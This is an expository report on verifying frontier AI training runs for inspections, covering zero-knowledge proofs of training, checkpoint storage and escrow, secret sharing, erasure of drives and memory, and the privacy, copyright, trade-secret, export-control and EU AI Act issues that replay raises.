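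Proving only a sample of whole training steps would still take too much computing if a proof takes a million times as much computing as the work it covers. Proving one of 100,000 steps would then take ten times as much computing as the entire run. A practical system would have to prove only small samples of the work within each step.

### A design for proving a full training run

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed such a system in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. The overhead is small because most of the proving happens later, and only for the samples the verifier requests.

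1. Before training, the prover commits to its data, starting weights and a *training specification*, which describes the architecture, the optimizer and the division of work among chips. The verifier commits to a secret random number.
2. During training, the chips hash six tables of numbers in every layer at every step. They arrange the hashes in a tree, so the prover can later reveal one entry and show that it belonged to the original table. Separate devices, called taps, hash the traffic between servers.
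3. Once these records are final, the verifier reveals its number, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
4. The prover reloads the weights for a chosen step and repeats the step on its own GPUs.
5. A public checking program, also on the prover's machines, recalculates the chosen entries and compares them with the hashes.
6. The prover sends a proof that the checking program ran correctly. The proof takes up about 200 kB, and a laptop can check it in milliseconds.

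Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of thousands of multiplications. The program checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries per matrix. If the prover had falsified 1% of a matrix's entries, the program would have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing all the false ones. To catch changes to 0.1% of the entries with the same certainty, it would have to check ten times as many.

Earlier systems usually build the architecture into the equations, so the verifier has to know it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training therefore don't hide the training process, which is often a trade secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) also makes the declared architecture public and hides only the weights and intermediate results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use one checking program for every model and give it the specification as secret input, but the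 verifier could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size. Their formal description also makes some hyperparameters public, including the training schedule, so the parties would have to keep valuable settings out of the public hyperparameters.

The same machinery can enforce a compute limit. Every proof updates a running total of operations and fails if the total exceeds the declared maximum. Suppose the prover secretly trains on α times as much text as it declared, spread evenly over the run. Checking the inputs at Q random positions would then expose it with probability

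1 − α^(−Q)

An inspector needs seven checks for a 99% chance of catching a prover that doubled its data, and 49 if the prover added only 10%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit costs $15,000 to $25,000.

### What the researchers measured and what they estimated

The largest part of the overhead comes from making training exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this by training a model with seven billion weights on eight GPUs. Training slowed by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with texts of 8,192. They also tested a hashing program, which added 1.6% to 3.3%, and expect an improved version to add 0.5% to 1.5%. The total for a model nearly 60 times larger is an extrapolation that leaves out *tensor parallelism*, a common way of splitting each layer among GPUs. The repeatable settings they tried for tensor parallelism cut communication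 speed by 64% or 89%.

They have not built the proving system. They estimated its cost by assuming a proving speed and guessing that each multiplication and addition needs about 90 equations. On those assumptions, a proof covering all the layers in one training step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost $14,000. Running 10,000 small checks, 600 medium ones and ten full steps would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

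The price of $14,000 per step seems too low for a realistic step. The calculation assumes that 2,048 tokens pass through each matrix, but a step in the trillion-weight example has 16 million. To check one entry in the combined gradient, the program has to add up contributions from every token in the batch. With 16 million tokens, the same formulas give roughly $3 million per step. The prover could commit to separate gradients for small parts of the batch and prove only some of them, but then changes confined to a few parts would be harder to detect.

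The cheap mixture also offers less assurance than the strongest figures in the paper. A verifier that sampled 1,000 steps would miss a prover that had corrupted 1% of its steps only about once in 23,000 runs, but the researchers estimate that 500 to 1,000 full-step challenges would cost $7 million to $14 million. Even with 1,000 sampled steps, a single corrupted step among 100,000 would have only a 1% chance of being checked.

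Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a usable prototype would take about three years. Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use, and the team acknowledges that a fundamental obstacle to doing so would force a redesign. The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centers.

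The taps bring back part of the problem that the proofs were meant to solve. In the stronger version of the design, the verifier owns the taps, which read the numbers passing between servers, including gradients. The prover has to trust that they release only hashes. The security analysis assumes that each tap also holds a secret key unknown to the verifier, which is hard to guarantee when the verifier supplied the tap. The analysis doesn't cover compromised taps or side channels. The parties would need the same inspections and shielding as for the Secure Gateway Device, but for taps on cables inside the cluster.

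### Rounding and missing equations

Most proof systems calculate with whole numbers in a *finite field*, where the order of addition never matters. This allows powerful shortcuts. To check that A · B = C for three square matrices with n rows, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A · (B · r) = C · r

For n = 10,000, this takes about 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion to recalculate A · B. On a GPU, rounding would make the two sides of the equation differ slightly, so an honest prover would fail the test. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recalculate individual entries, including the rounding.

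Other systems prove the computations of a whole-number approximation of the model. In the 2026 experiments on tiny models, this made proofs about ten times faster. The approximate model sometimes chose a different token from the real one, so a cheating prover could hide about 0.3 bits in each token. For training, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) sets the permitted approximation errors in advance. Its proofs also enforce quotas on where the training examples come from, while keeping the examples and gradients secret. However, permitting errors gives the prover some freedom at every step, and the effects could accumulate over a long run.

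A proof is also only as good as its equations. Suppose a program has to divide x by 8 and round down to y. It needs two conditions:

x = 8y + r and 0 ≤ r < 8

For x = 20, the only solution is y = 2 with r = 4. If the programmer forgets the second condition, the prover can claim y = 1 with r = 12, and the proof will pass. Such omissions have occurred repeatedly in proof software, and ordinary testing may not reveal them because honest proofs still work. Checking GPU arithmetic requires many such conditions. Both sides can at least examine the checking program, since it is public and contains none of the prover's secrets.

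### Replay rooms, prover-side replay and proofs compared

| | Replay room | Prover-side replay | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's access to secrets | Its cluster reads every file for the segment | Hashing devices read network traffic | Taps read traffic between servers in Peigné-Lefebvre's design |
| What the verifier learns | Verdicts and any leaks | Hashes, sizes and running times | Verdicts, hashes, number of steps and approximate model size |
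| Can it check a compute limit? | Yes, for the declared run | It can limit each separate computation | Yes, for the declared run |
| Can it find forbidden data? | Yes, with screening programs | No | Only with a screening program that the prover can run inside the proof |
| Can it check the training method? | Yes, if someone may read the code | No | It can show that the run followed a hidden specification, and prove agreed facts about it |
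| Progress | Written design | Published protocols | Small proofs work, but none covers a large training run |

Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for replay in an isolated room. Trying replay first makes sense for rules about data, because a proof can check only what the parties have written as a program. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags less than an agreed share of the training text. A prover that knows the classifier could reword forbidden text until it passes, but a person reading a sample might notice it.

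Checking a compute limit requires no such judgment, so proofs would be worth building for that purpose if someone can do it at the estimated cost. For a ban on large training runs, prover-side replay could protect weights and training methods before better proofs exist, if both sides accept the hashing devices.

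## Custody, escrow and destruction of copies

A replay is possible only if the prover still has the files. In the hypothetical trillion-weight run, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps produces 1,000 checkpoints of 14 TB each, or 14,000 TB in total, while the training text for the whole run adds only about 6 TB. A developer that didn't expect an inspection might keep only a few checkpoints. Each extra checkpoint is another full copy of the model that somebody could steal, and it fits on a single large drive.

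In Cankaya's design, the prover keeps the files for as long as an inspection might need them, a period the two sides would have to negotiate, and the verifier holds only hashes. Such periods can be short when the records are bulky. At its strictest level, a US rule that the government withdrew in May 2026 required federal agencies to keep complete recordings of their network traffic for 72 hours.

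### Choosing segments early

SciCheck, the replay check that Nguyen and colleagues designed for scientists, greatly reduces the storage the trainer needs. After each epoch, or full pass through the data, the trainer combines the hashes of all its checkpoints into one value and publishes it. A random number generated only after that, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, determines which segments the verifier will check. The trainer keeps the files for those segments and deletes the rest. In tests on small networks, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. For one network with 300,000 weights, storage fell from 2.3 GB to 140 MB.

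Large language models are trained on most of their text only once, so the two sides would need a different interval. If the verifier chose segments after every 10,000 steps and replay was exact, a hash could replace the weights at the end of each segment. The prover would then hold the latest 100 checkpoints, or 1.4 PB, plus those already chosen. With 60 segments chosen over the whole run, storage would peak at about 2.2 PB. The peak would be lower if segments were checked in the replay room during training and the prover then deleted their checkpoints too.

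The prover must not be able to tell when the checks are over. SciCheck's tests used ten segments from 25 epochs, so there is about a two-in-three chance that none comes from the last epoch. A prover that had already seen all ten choices would know it could safely fabricate the rest. The simulated cheaters didn't exploit this, and Nguyen and colleagues have not yet implemented the published commitments.

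They suggest deciding separately, with a fixed probability, whether to check each segment. At 6% per segment, the verifier in the trillion-weight example would still check about 60 segments, and earlier choices would reveal nothing about later ones.

After the prover deletes the files, the verifier can still use the hashes to confirm that each segment starts from the weights the previous segment produced, and that the last segment ends with the finished model. Without this check, a prover could submit segments from one run and the model from another.

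Early deletion has a serious drawback, because the verifier can never retest those segments with better methods, as it could under Cankaya's design. Anti-doping authorities store athletes' samples for up to ten years so they can retest them with newer methods, and retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics exposed doping by more than 100 athletes.

A prover that can repeat its training exactly could compromise by keeping the text and every tenth checkpoint, which would take up about 1.4 PB. It could then recreate any missing checkpoint with at most 900 steps of training, less than 1% of the run. It would also have to keep the old software and suitable chips.

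### Who holds the files and the keys

If the prover keeps all the files itself, the inspection creates no new storage site for a rival to attack. The prover can destroy an incriminating file, but it then fails the challenge for that file. An honest prover could also fail a challenge because a drive broke, since roughly 1% of data-center drives fail in a typical year. It can protect itself by keeping a second copy, but that gives thieves twice as many drives to target.

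The two sides could instead disconnect the drives, so that hackers couldn't reach them over a network, and lock them in a cage at the prover's site with a seal from each side. Hashes already reveal altered files, so the seals would mainly help to explain missing ones. If a drive failed while the seals were intact, an accident would be a more believable explanation. The prover would still control the building, though, and could damage the drives with heat without opening the cage.

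An *escrow agent* is a third party that holds something valuable and releases it under agreed conditions. Companies that depend on a supplier's software often have the supplier deposit its source code with an agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt. Agents sell several levels of verification, from listing the deposited files to compiling the program from them. A customer who pays for none of these may not discover that the deposit is incomplete until they need it.

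For replay, hashes would make it easy to check that an escrow deposit was complete. But an escrow agent with working copies of several frontier models would be an obvious target for intelligence services, and its country's government could seize the files. Escrow would also require the files to leave the prover's building, which Cankaya's design avoids.

The prover can also encrypt the checkpoints, keep them on site and distribute only the key. *Threshold secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key so that a set number of holders must cooperate to recover it. Suppose the key is 7, any two of three holders should be able to recover it, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 11. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and calculates

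f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 11)

The three shares are f(1) = 1, f(2) = 6 and f(3) = 0. Any two shares determine the line, and the key is the line's value at x = 0. The first two shares show that the line rises by 5 at each step, so the key is 1 − 5 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. A holder who has only the first share learns nothing about the key, because for each possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through that share. Real keys are split in the same way, but with numbers of about 77 digits.

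If a thief had an independent 5% chance of obtaining each of the three shares, the chance of obtaining at least the two needed to open the files would be about 0.7%. If the prover, the verifier and a third party each held one share, the verifier and the third party could open the files together without the prover's consent. Requiring all three shares would prevent this, but losing any one share would then make all the evidence unreadable.

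The rules could instead require the prover's share and one of the other two. The prover could still block a replay, but refusing a challenge would count as a failure anyway.

| Arrangement | Who can steal the files | Who can obstruct a replay | Who can destroy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover keeps everything | The prover's staff and hackers | The prover | The prover |
| Sealed storage at the prover's site | Anyone who gets past the guards and opens the cage | Either side, by refusing to attend the opening | The prover, by damaging the cage or its contents |
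| Escrow agent | The agent's staff, hackers and the agent's government | The agent and its government | The agent and its government |
| Encrypted files on site, with any two of three shares needed | Two holders who also obtain the encrypted files | The prover, or any two holders | The prover, or any two holders |

Secret sharing doesn't show that the encrypted files are genuine. A prover could encrypt random data, and nobody would notice until a machine in the replay room decrypted a file and compared it with its hash. To decrypt the file, the machine has to assemble the complete key, as an enclave does when it receives one from a key server. The machine then contains both the key and the decrypted files, and the prover will want it to erase them.

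### Erasing flash drives

The usual reference for erasing data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which NIST, the American standards agency, revised for the second time in September 2025. It defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". A rival state could spend far more effort than a thief who buys used drives, so a method adequate for an office computer may not be enough after a replay.

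The guidelines distinguish three levels. *Clearing* protects against ordinary recovery software, *purging* also protects against laboratory techniques, and *destroying* leaves the drive unusable as well.

Overwriting a file is unreliable on flash storage, which almost all AI servers use. A flash drive spreads its writes across many cells so that the cells wear evenly, and keeps some cells in reserve. When a computer overwrites a file, the drive may put the new data in different cells and leave the old data where the computer can't reach it. The University of Tennessee's *Appendix 3 Sanitization Methods* warns that normal read and write commands may not reach every area that has held sensitive data.

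In Revision 2, NIST removed its detailed instructions for overwriting, resetting or shredding flash drives. It instead recommends following IEEE 2883, specifications from the US National Security Agency (NSA) or another standard that the organization has approved. IEEE 2883 specifies techniques for each type of drive and connection, according to a presentation by the storage industry association SNIA (2022). Purging a flash drive usually means sending it a built-in command to reset all its cells, including the spare ones. The drive's firmware carries out the command, so the prover has to trust the manufacturer, or the verifier if the verifier supplied the drive.

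NIST still gives detailed guidance on *cryptographic erasure*, which means deleting the key to encrypted data. Erasing a 32-byte key can make a 14 TB checkpoint unreadable almost instantly, but only if the drive never held an unencrypted version and no copy of the key survives. If the prover used a separate key for each checkpoint, it could follow SciCheck's schedule by deleting keys instead of wiping petabytes of storage. If a key were split among three holders, at least two would have to delete their shares, and each would have to trust that the other had done so.

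Physically destroying drives avoids relying on their firmware. IBM's *SevOne Data Destruction Process* cites an American defense standard that requires shredding flash drives into pieces less than 2 mm long. But modern flash chips store more than a gigabyte per square millimeter, so a piece that small could still hold several gigabytes. Reading a broken chip would be extremely difficult, and a fragment would not be enough to reconstruct a whole model, but it could contain a complete training recipe. Returna's *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88*, a company blog post, reports that IEEE 2883 no longer accepts shredding as a method of destruction. Melting or burning the chips would be safer.

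### Deletion orders and unknown copies

All these methods require someone to know where the drives are. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the public draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, assume that an organization knows where its information is, and warn that otherwise it will probably lose control of some of it. Even an honest company may have forgotten a backup, and a dishonest one can keep a copy on a disconnected drive and edit the logs that recorded the transfer.

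In a replay agreement, a verifier can't easily prove that it kept no files from the replay, and a prover can't easily prove that it deleted a forbidden model, because either could keep a copy on one hidden drive. Weapons inspectors have an easier task. Under the INF Treaty, they watched the other side destroy its missiles, which it could not have replaced in secret without a factory.

Regulators and courts have mostly accepted a written assurance that copies were destroyed. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The order required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms, along with the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, and to confirm the deletion in a statement under penalty of perjury. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face-recognition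 images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the downloaded files and their copies within 30 days of the final judgment, and to certify this in writing. The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete any models, and it exempted files that Anthropic had a legal duty to preserve, for example as evidence in other lawsuits.

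None of these agreements used an outside search to confirm that no copies remained. A company's sworn statement provides some assurance, because employees can report a lie and courts can punish it. That assurance would be much weaker if a government had ordered the lie.

The destruction of copies is easier to confirm if the files never leave a guarded room. If the prover has watched every cable and exit since it loaded the files, any remaining copies should be inside the room, and the prover only has to confirm that the machines there are empty.

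### Filling a machine's memory to prove it is empty

In a *proof of secure erasure*, one party sends a machine enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for the data at random positions. If the machine kept some of its old files, it had to discard some of the random data to make room, so it can't answer every possible request.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a note from the engineering company Amodo Design, estimates that filling an AI rack with 500 TB of random data over a fast network link would take two to three hours. Amodo therefore lets the machine generate the data itself. In Amodo's example the verifier checks the prover's servers, but after a replay the prover would check the verifier's machine:

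1. The prover sends a short random starting value, called a seed.
2. The machine uses the seed to calculate a long series of 32-byte *labels*, which overwrite its memory.
3. The prover requests labels from random positions and measures how long each answer takes.
4. The prover compares the answers with its own calculations.

The time limit stops the machine from discarding labels and recalculating them on request. Each label is a hash of its position n and of some earlier labels, p₁ to pₖ:

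L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

To recreate one missing label, the machine may have to recreate a long chain of others. Amodo's processor could calculate about 41 million hashes per second, or 41,000 in the assumed limit of one millisecond. The team arranged the labels so that replacing a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes.

Many labels in such a series would be too easy to recreate, so the machine calculates them only as intermediate steps and doesn't store them. Filling 130 GiB with one large series would take 61 hours, because the machine would have to calculate 9.1 trillion labels to store 4.4 billion. Dividing the memory into small sections, each with its own series, greatly reduces the work.

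Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory along with an attached drive. It then measured the speed on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Scaled up to one tray of a GB200 rack, these results suggest that wiping the processor and GPU memory would take about 43 minutes. Amodo corrected an earlier version of its figures, which had counted labels that were too easy to recreate.

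Drives take much longer to wipe. Amodo's 1 TB test drive wrote at its advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second for the first 12 GiB, then slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Filling it took about an hour and a half. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would need more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives at once might shorten this. Both GB200 times are estimates, since Amodo has not wiped such a system.

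A replay machine could avoid the delay by having no drives. A Vera Rubin rack's GPU memory can hold the full training state, so the rack could receive the files over the room's optical fiber without writing them to disk. A wipe of about 43 minutes after each day-long replay would then add only about 3% to the inspection time.

All connected devices have to be full at the same time, or a cheater could move the files from one to another during the wipe. The answers must also come from the machine being tested. Cankaya estimates that fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, and fetching it from local memory about a tenth of a microsecond, but knows of no demonstration that a tester on the network can tell the two apart. In a replay room, the parties could unplug the cables between machines.

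The prover also has to know how much memory the machine contains. A hidden memory chip would go unnoticed, and network switches contain memory that Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe. Some memory always stays unwiped because it holds the program that performs the wipe. Amodo expects to reduce this to less than 1 GiB, but the spare cells inside flash drives are harder to reach and could total more than 100 TB in a full rack with drives.

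A few hundred requests for random labels are enough to find a large gap, such as 1% of the labels. But a 10 kB training recipe takes the space of only 313 labels, and finding a gap that small in 130 GiB with 95% probability would take about 42 million requests. The recipe would also fit about 100,000 times into the 1 GiB that the wipe can't reach.

A memory wipe can assure the prover that the weights are gone, but not that its training methods are. The prover would probably insist that the machines stay in the guarded room until both sides can destroy them. The verifier might want this too, because its machines may contain secret tests. At MIRI's price of about $4 million per rack, destroying three racks would cost around $12 million.

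## Privacy, copyright and licensing limits on showing training data

A developer that agrees to a replay may still not have the right to show inspectors everything. Much of its training data came from other people, and laws and contracts restrict what the developer may pass on. The weights and code belong to the developer, but export rules may limit who can see them.

Suppose the million documents in the hypothetical segment include:

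- a forum page that describes the illness of a named woman in France
- a newspaper article that the developer licensed from the publisher
- a conversation between a German user and the developer's chatbot
- a program file from a public code repository

Inspectors could read these four items in a guarded room, or a machine could process them and release only a verdict. Using a machine solves some of the legal problems because no person views the items, but the machine still copies and processes all four.

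### Names and conversations under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. It applies to the forum page and the conversation, to the article if it names anyone, and to the program file if it contains the author's email address.

Repeating a training step processes the personal data in it again, so the prover needs a legal basis even if nobody reads the text. A legal obligation is enough only if it comes from EU or member state law, so an order from a foreign inspectorate does not qualify. Without such a law, the prover would probably rely on its "legitimate interests". *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, explains how this test applies to AI developers. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real.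 There must be no less intrusive way to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. If a machine can answer the inspectors' question, the prover would struggle to justify letting people read the text.

The forum page is harder to justify because the GDPR gives health information special protection. The EDPB cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item makes it unlawful to process the whole set, unless an exception applies. A segment of a million documents almost certainly contains such an item. One exception covers information that people have clearly chosen to make public about themselves, but it wouldn't apply if somebody else wrote about the woman's illness. Developers already have this problem when they train, and hiding the text from inspectors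 doesn't remove it.

The main question about the conversation is whether the developer may use it for a new purpose. The user wanted an answer, and the developer may have told her that it would also use her words to improve its models. Without her consent or a specific law, the developer can use them for an inspection only if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Encrypting the conversation and letting only a machine check it would help the developer argue that it is. The EDPB's opinion contains no analysis of compatibility, so the question is unsettled.

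In the publishers' lawsuit against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Removing details would not work for a replay, which needs the exact text, because an edited conversation would no longer match its hash. If a user has a conversation erased, as the GDPR often entitles them to do, the prover might have to break the law or fail the challenge.

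Whether the verifier also processes personal data depends on what it can access. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) explains a Court of Justice ruling that coded data can be personal for the organization that holds the key, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply this ruling and disregard an organization that can't access the data, has no meaningful connection to anyone who can, and is unlikely to receive it. A verifier that receives only a "pass" from an enclave comes close to this description, but one with its own cluster in Cankaya's room fits it less well because its machine reads the decrypted text.

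A treaty couldn't solve this just by forbidding inspectors to look at the data. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but not if there is evidence that they might gain more by breaking it than they risk. It also lists foreign intelligence agencies among the possible intruders. Even a verifier that sees none of the data might share legal responsibility with the prover, because the Court of Justice has held that an organization can be a "joint controller" of data it can't access if it helps decide why and how the data is processed. A verifier that chooses the segments and the checks arguably helps decide this, though no court appears to have considered the question for replay.

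The GDPR also restricts sending personal data outside the EU, and EDPB guidance treats remote access from abroad as a transfer. This restriction is largely avoided if the files stay in the EU and only a verdict leaves. The law is less clear when a foreign official reads the conversation in a room in Germany, because the text stays in the country but a foreign government learns what it contains.

Weights may contain personal data too. The EDPB says information about people can remain "absorbed" in them, and leaves regulators to judge each model separately. A checkpoint may therefore need the same protection as the training text.

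These rules may change. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the EU's member states agreed on October 21, 2026 to seek a new article on when coded data counts as personal. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relays criticism from the privacy group noyb, describes another proposed article that would presume a legitimate interest for companies that train or use AI. It is unclear whether this presumption would cover replaying a training run for an inspector. The European Parliament still has to adopt its position before negotiations can begin.

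### Data stored in China

Under Chinese rules from March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. It also needs one if it has sent abroad ordinary personal information about at least a million people, or sensitive personal information about at least 10,000, since January 1 of the current year. Smaller transfers may require a standard contract or a certificate. Under official guidance, data stored in China also counts as sent abroad if a foreign organization can look it up or download it. Letting foreign inspectors search the training batches from a terminal would probably count. There is a stronger argument that a sealed machine that releases only verdicts does not send data abroad, but it is unsettled whether using a foreign-owned cluster inside China would count as doing so.

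China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law forbid giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Treaty inspectors might count as foreign law enforcement. If each challenge needed separate approval, the Chinese government could block any challenge it expected a Chinese developer to fail.

Since April 2025, a US rule has banned or restricted certain commercial deals that give China access to large sets of sensitive data about Americans. The rule exempts transactions that federal law or an international agreement requires, so a treaty that required inspections could avoid these limits.

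### Copyright in the replayed text

Copyright protects the article and the program file, and usually the forum page and the user's side of the conversation. Replay copies them into the machine's memory, and a copy can infringe copyright even if no person reads it. EU law covers temporary copies. American courts require a copy to last more than a "transitory" period. One appeals court treated a program loaded into memory as a copy, while another decided that video data held in a buffer for about a second was not one. A batch that stayed in the replay machine for hours would probably count as a copy.

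In the United States, the prover could argue *fair use*, an exception to copyright that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. A copy made for replay also replaces no sale and serves an official purpose. But no court appears to have ruled on copying for replay.

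If the US government ordered the replay, another statute could be more useful. When someone copies a work for the government with its consent, the copyright owner can sue only the government, and only for money, so a publisher couldn't stop the inspection.

EU law has several exceptions that might apply, though lawmakers wrote none of them for replay:

| Exception | Why it might apply | Why it might not |
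|---|---|---|
| Temporary copies | The machine makes them automatically and then erases them | They must serve a lawful use, and the exception doesn't cover a long-term archive |
| Text and data mining | Replay repeats the original computer analysis of the text | Its purpose is to check a company, and publishers can opt out of commercial mining |
| Public security and official proceedings | A state inspection may be either | Member states need not adopt it, and the EU's software directive has no such exception for the program file |

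Courts disagree on whether model weights are copies of the works used in training, and hiding the training files from human inspectors doesn't settle that question. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorized. The same month, the High Court in London found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on.

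### News licenses and customer terms

A copyright exception doesn't automatically release a developer from its contracts. Suppose a license for news articles allows training but forbids giving the articles to third parties. The developer would break the contract by letting inspectors read an article, and might also break it by loading one onto a cluster the inspectors own. The developer has a better defense if it runs the replay on its own machine and sends the inspectors only hashes.

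Confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, but that exception wouldn't cover a voluntary inspection. They often also require notice to the other party before disclosure. If the developer had to notify the publisher before each challenge, more people would learn which segments the verifier had chosen.

The program file is easier to share if it has an open-source license. Such licenses usually let anyone pass on copies that include the author's notice and the license text. But many public repositories have no license, so the authors keep their rights. Before sharing the conversation, the developer has to check what it promised the user. Privacy policies often mention disclosure to authorities, but a business customer may have negotiated stricter terms.

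### Trade secrets and inspectors

The law protects training methods as trade secrets only if their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property sets this standard, and American, European and Chinese laws have similar requirements. A developer can share a secret with someone who has a duty of confidentiality without losing protection, but can lose that protection by sharing it with someone who has no such duty.

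In 1984, the US Supreme Court ruled on pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. From 1972 to 1978, a statute had promised to keep data confidential if companies marked it as a trade secret. The court held that the government could owe Monsanto compensation for breaking this promise, but not for disclosing data submitted when the law made no such promise.

Replaying a training run without letting people view the data would help a developer show that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. It wouldn't provide a remedy if the secrets leaked anyway. A developer can sue a domestic inspector, but a foreign government may claim immunity.

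### Export rules inside the building

Under US export rules, a developer in California who shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese inspector has exported it to China. The rules expressly include visual inspection that reveals the technology, so letting inspectors view it in a reading room is especially risky. Replaying the training run without human viewing and giving inspectors only the verdict removes most of this obstacle, because the verdict reveals no training code.

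A foreign-owned cluster that reads the files on American soil is a less certain case. The rules exempt certain data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, but the cluster has to decrypt the files. A developer needs the same permission to knowingly supply a key that gives a foreigner access to controlled technology as it does to show the technology directly.

Whether the developer needs a license also depends on what it shows. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced controls on the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The hypothetical run used about 10²⁵, so it would have fallen below the limit. In May 2025 the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Older rules still restrict exports for certain military uses and to blacklisted organizations, even if the technology isn't on a control list. Before a rival's inspectors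 arrived, a developer would therefore need an official answer on whether showing them its weights and code requires a license.

China's Export Control Law also covers giving controlled technology to foreign organizations and individuals. A separate catalogue restricts the export of technologies such as personalized recommendations and some AI interfaces for speech and text, which might cover parts of a chatbot's training code. The rules behind the catalogue define an export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and an inspection doesn't clearly fit any of these. It is therefore unclear whether a Chinese developer would need a license for a replay.

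### What a treaty or statute would have to provide

| Obstacle | Effect of replay without human viewing | Legal provision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and purpose under the GDPR | Reduces it | An EU or national law that requires replay, defines its purpose and covers sensitive data |
| Erasure requests | Leaves it | A duty to keep committed data for a fixed period |
| Data transfers from the EU or China | Largely removes it if the files stay in place | Rules for foreign-owned machines, and approval in advance for all challenges |
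| Copyright | Leaves it | An exception that covers text and software, possibly with compensation |
| Licenses and customer terms | Reduces it | A duty that overrides conflicting clauses and lets the prover keep the choice of segments secret |
| Trade secrets | Reduces it | A duty of confidentiality, and compensation from the state whose inspectors leak a secret |
| Export control | Largely removes it for verdicts, but foreign-owned machines remain unsettled | A license exception for agreed inspections |

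The export exception has a precedent in US regulations, which contain one for items sent to the OPCW for its chemical inspections. Compensation for leaks would go further than the chemical treaty, under which the OPCW accepts no liability.

Courts can also block a treaty on privacy grounds. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data, partly because it allowed transfers of sensitive data without sufficient justification. An agreement that let foreign inspectors read user conversations could meet the same objection. Replaying the training run without letting anyone read the conversations would be easier to defend.

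### The EU's inspection powers since August 2026

The EU's AI Act already lets a regulator demand access to a developer's secrets. *Article 91* allows the European Commission to request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the replies are insufficient or the model may pose a systemic risk. Developers that refuse access risk a fine. Because these demands rest on EU law, they could also provide the legal obligation that the GDPR requires.

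The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules. Access may include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and anything else the company's employees can reach. This could be broader than METR's access at Anthropic, which excludes the model architecture.

The rules do not mention training data, mid-run checkpoints or repeating a training run. The list of permitted access isn't exhaustive, so the Commission could argue that replay is also permitted. It could also request training text under Article 91 as "additional information". A developer could reply that Article 92 gives access to a model, not to the history of its training, and the text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

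The European Commission can order a developer to switch off logs of evaluators' access when this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This would help keep the tests hidden from the developer, but it could conflict with the safeguards in Cankaya's replay room, where the prover protects its files by copying and checking every outgoing message. A law for replay would have to let the prover keep those checks while hiding the verifier's tests.

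The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep business secrets confidential. A developer can object to an expert but has no veto, whereas a state can reject inspectors in advance under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

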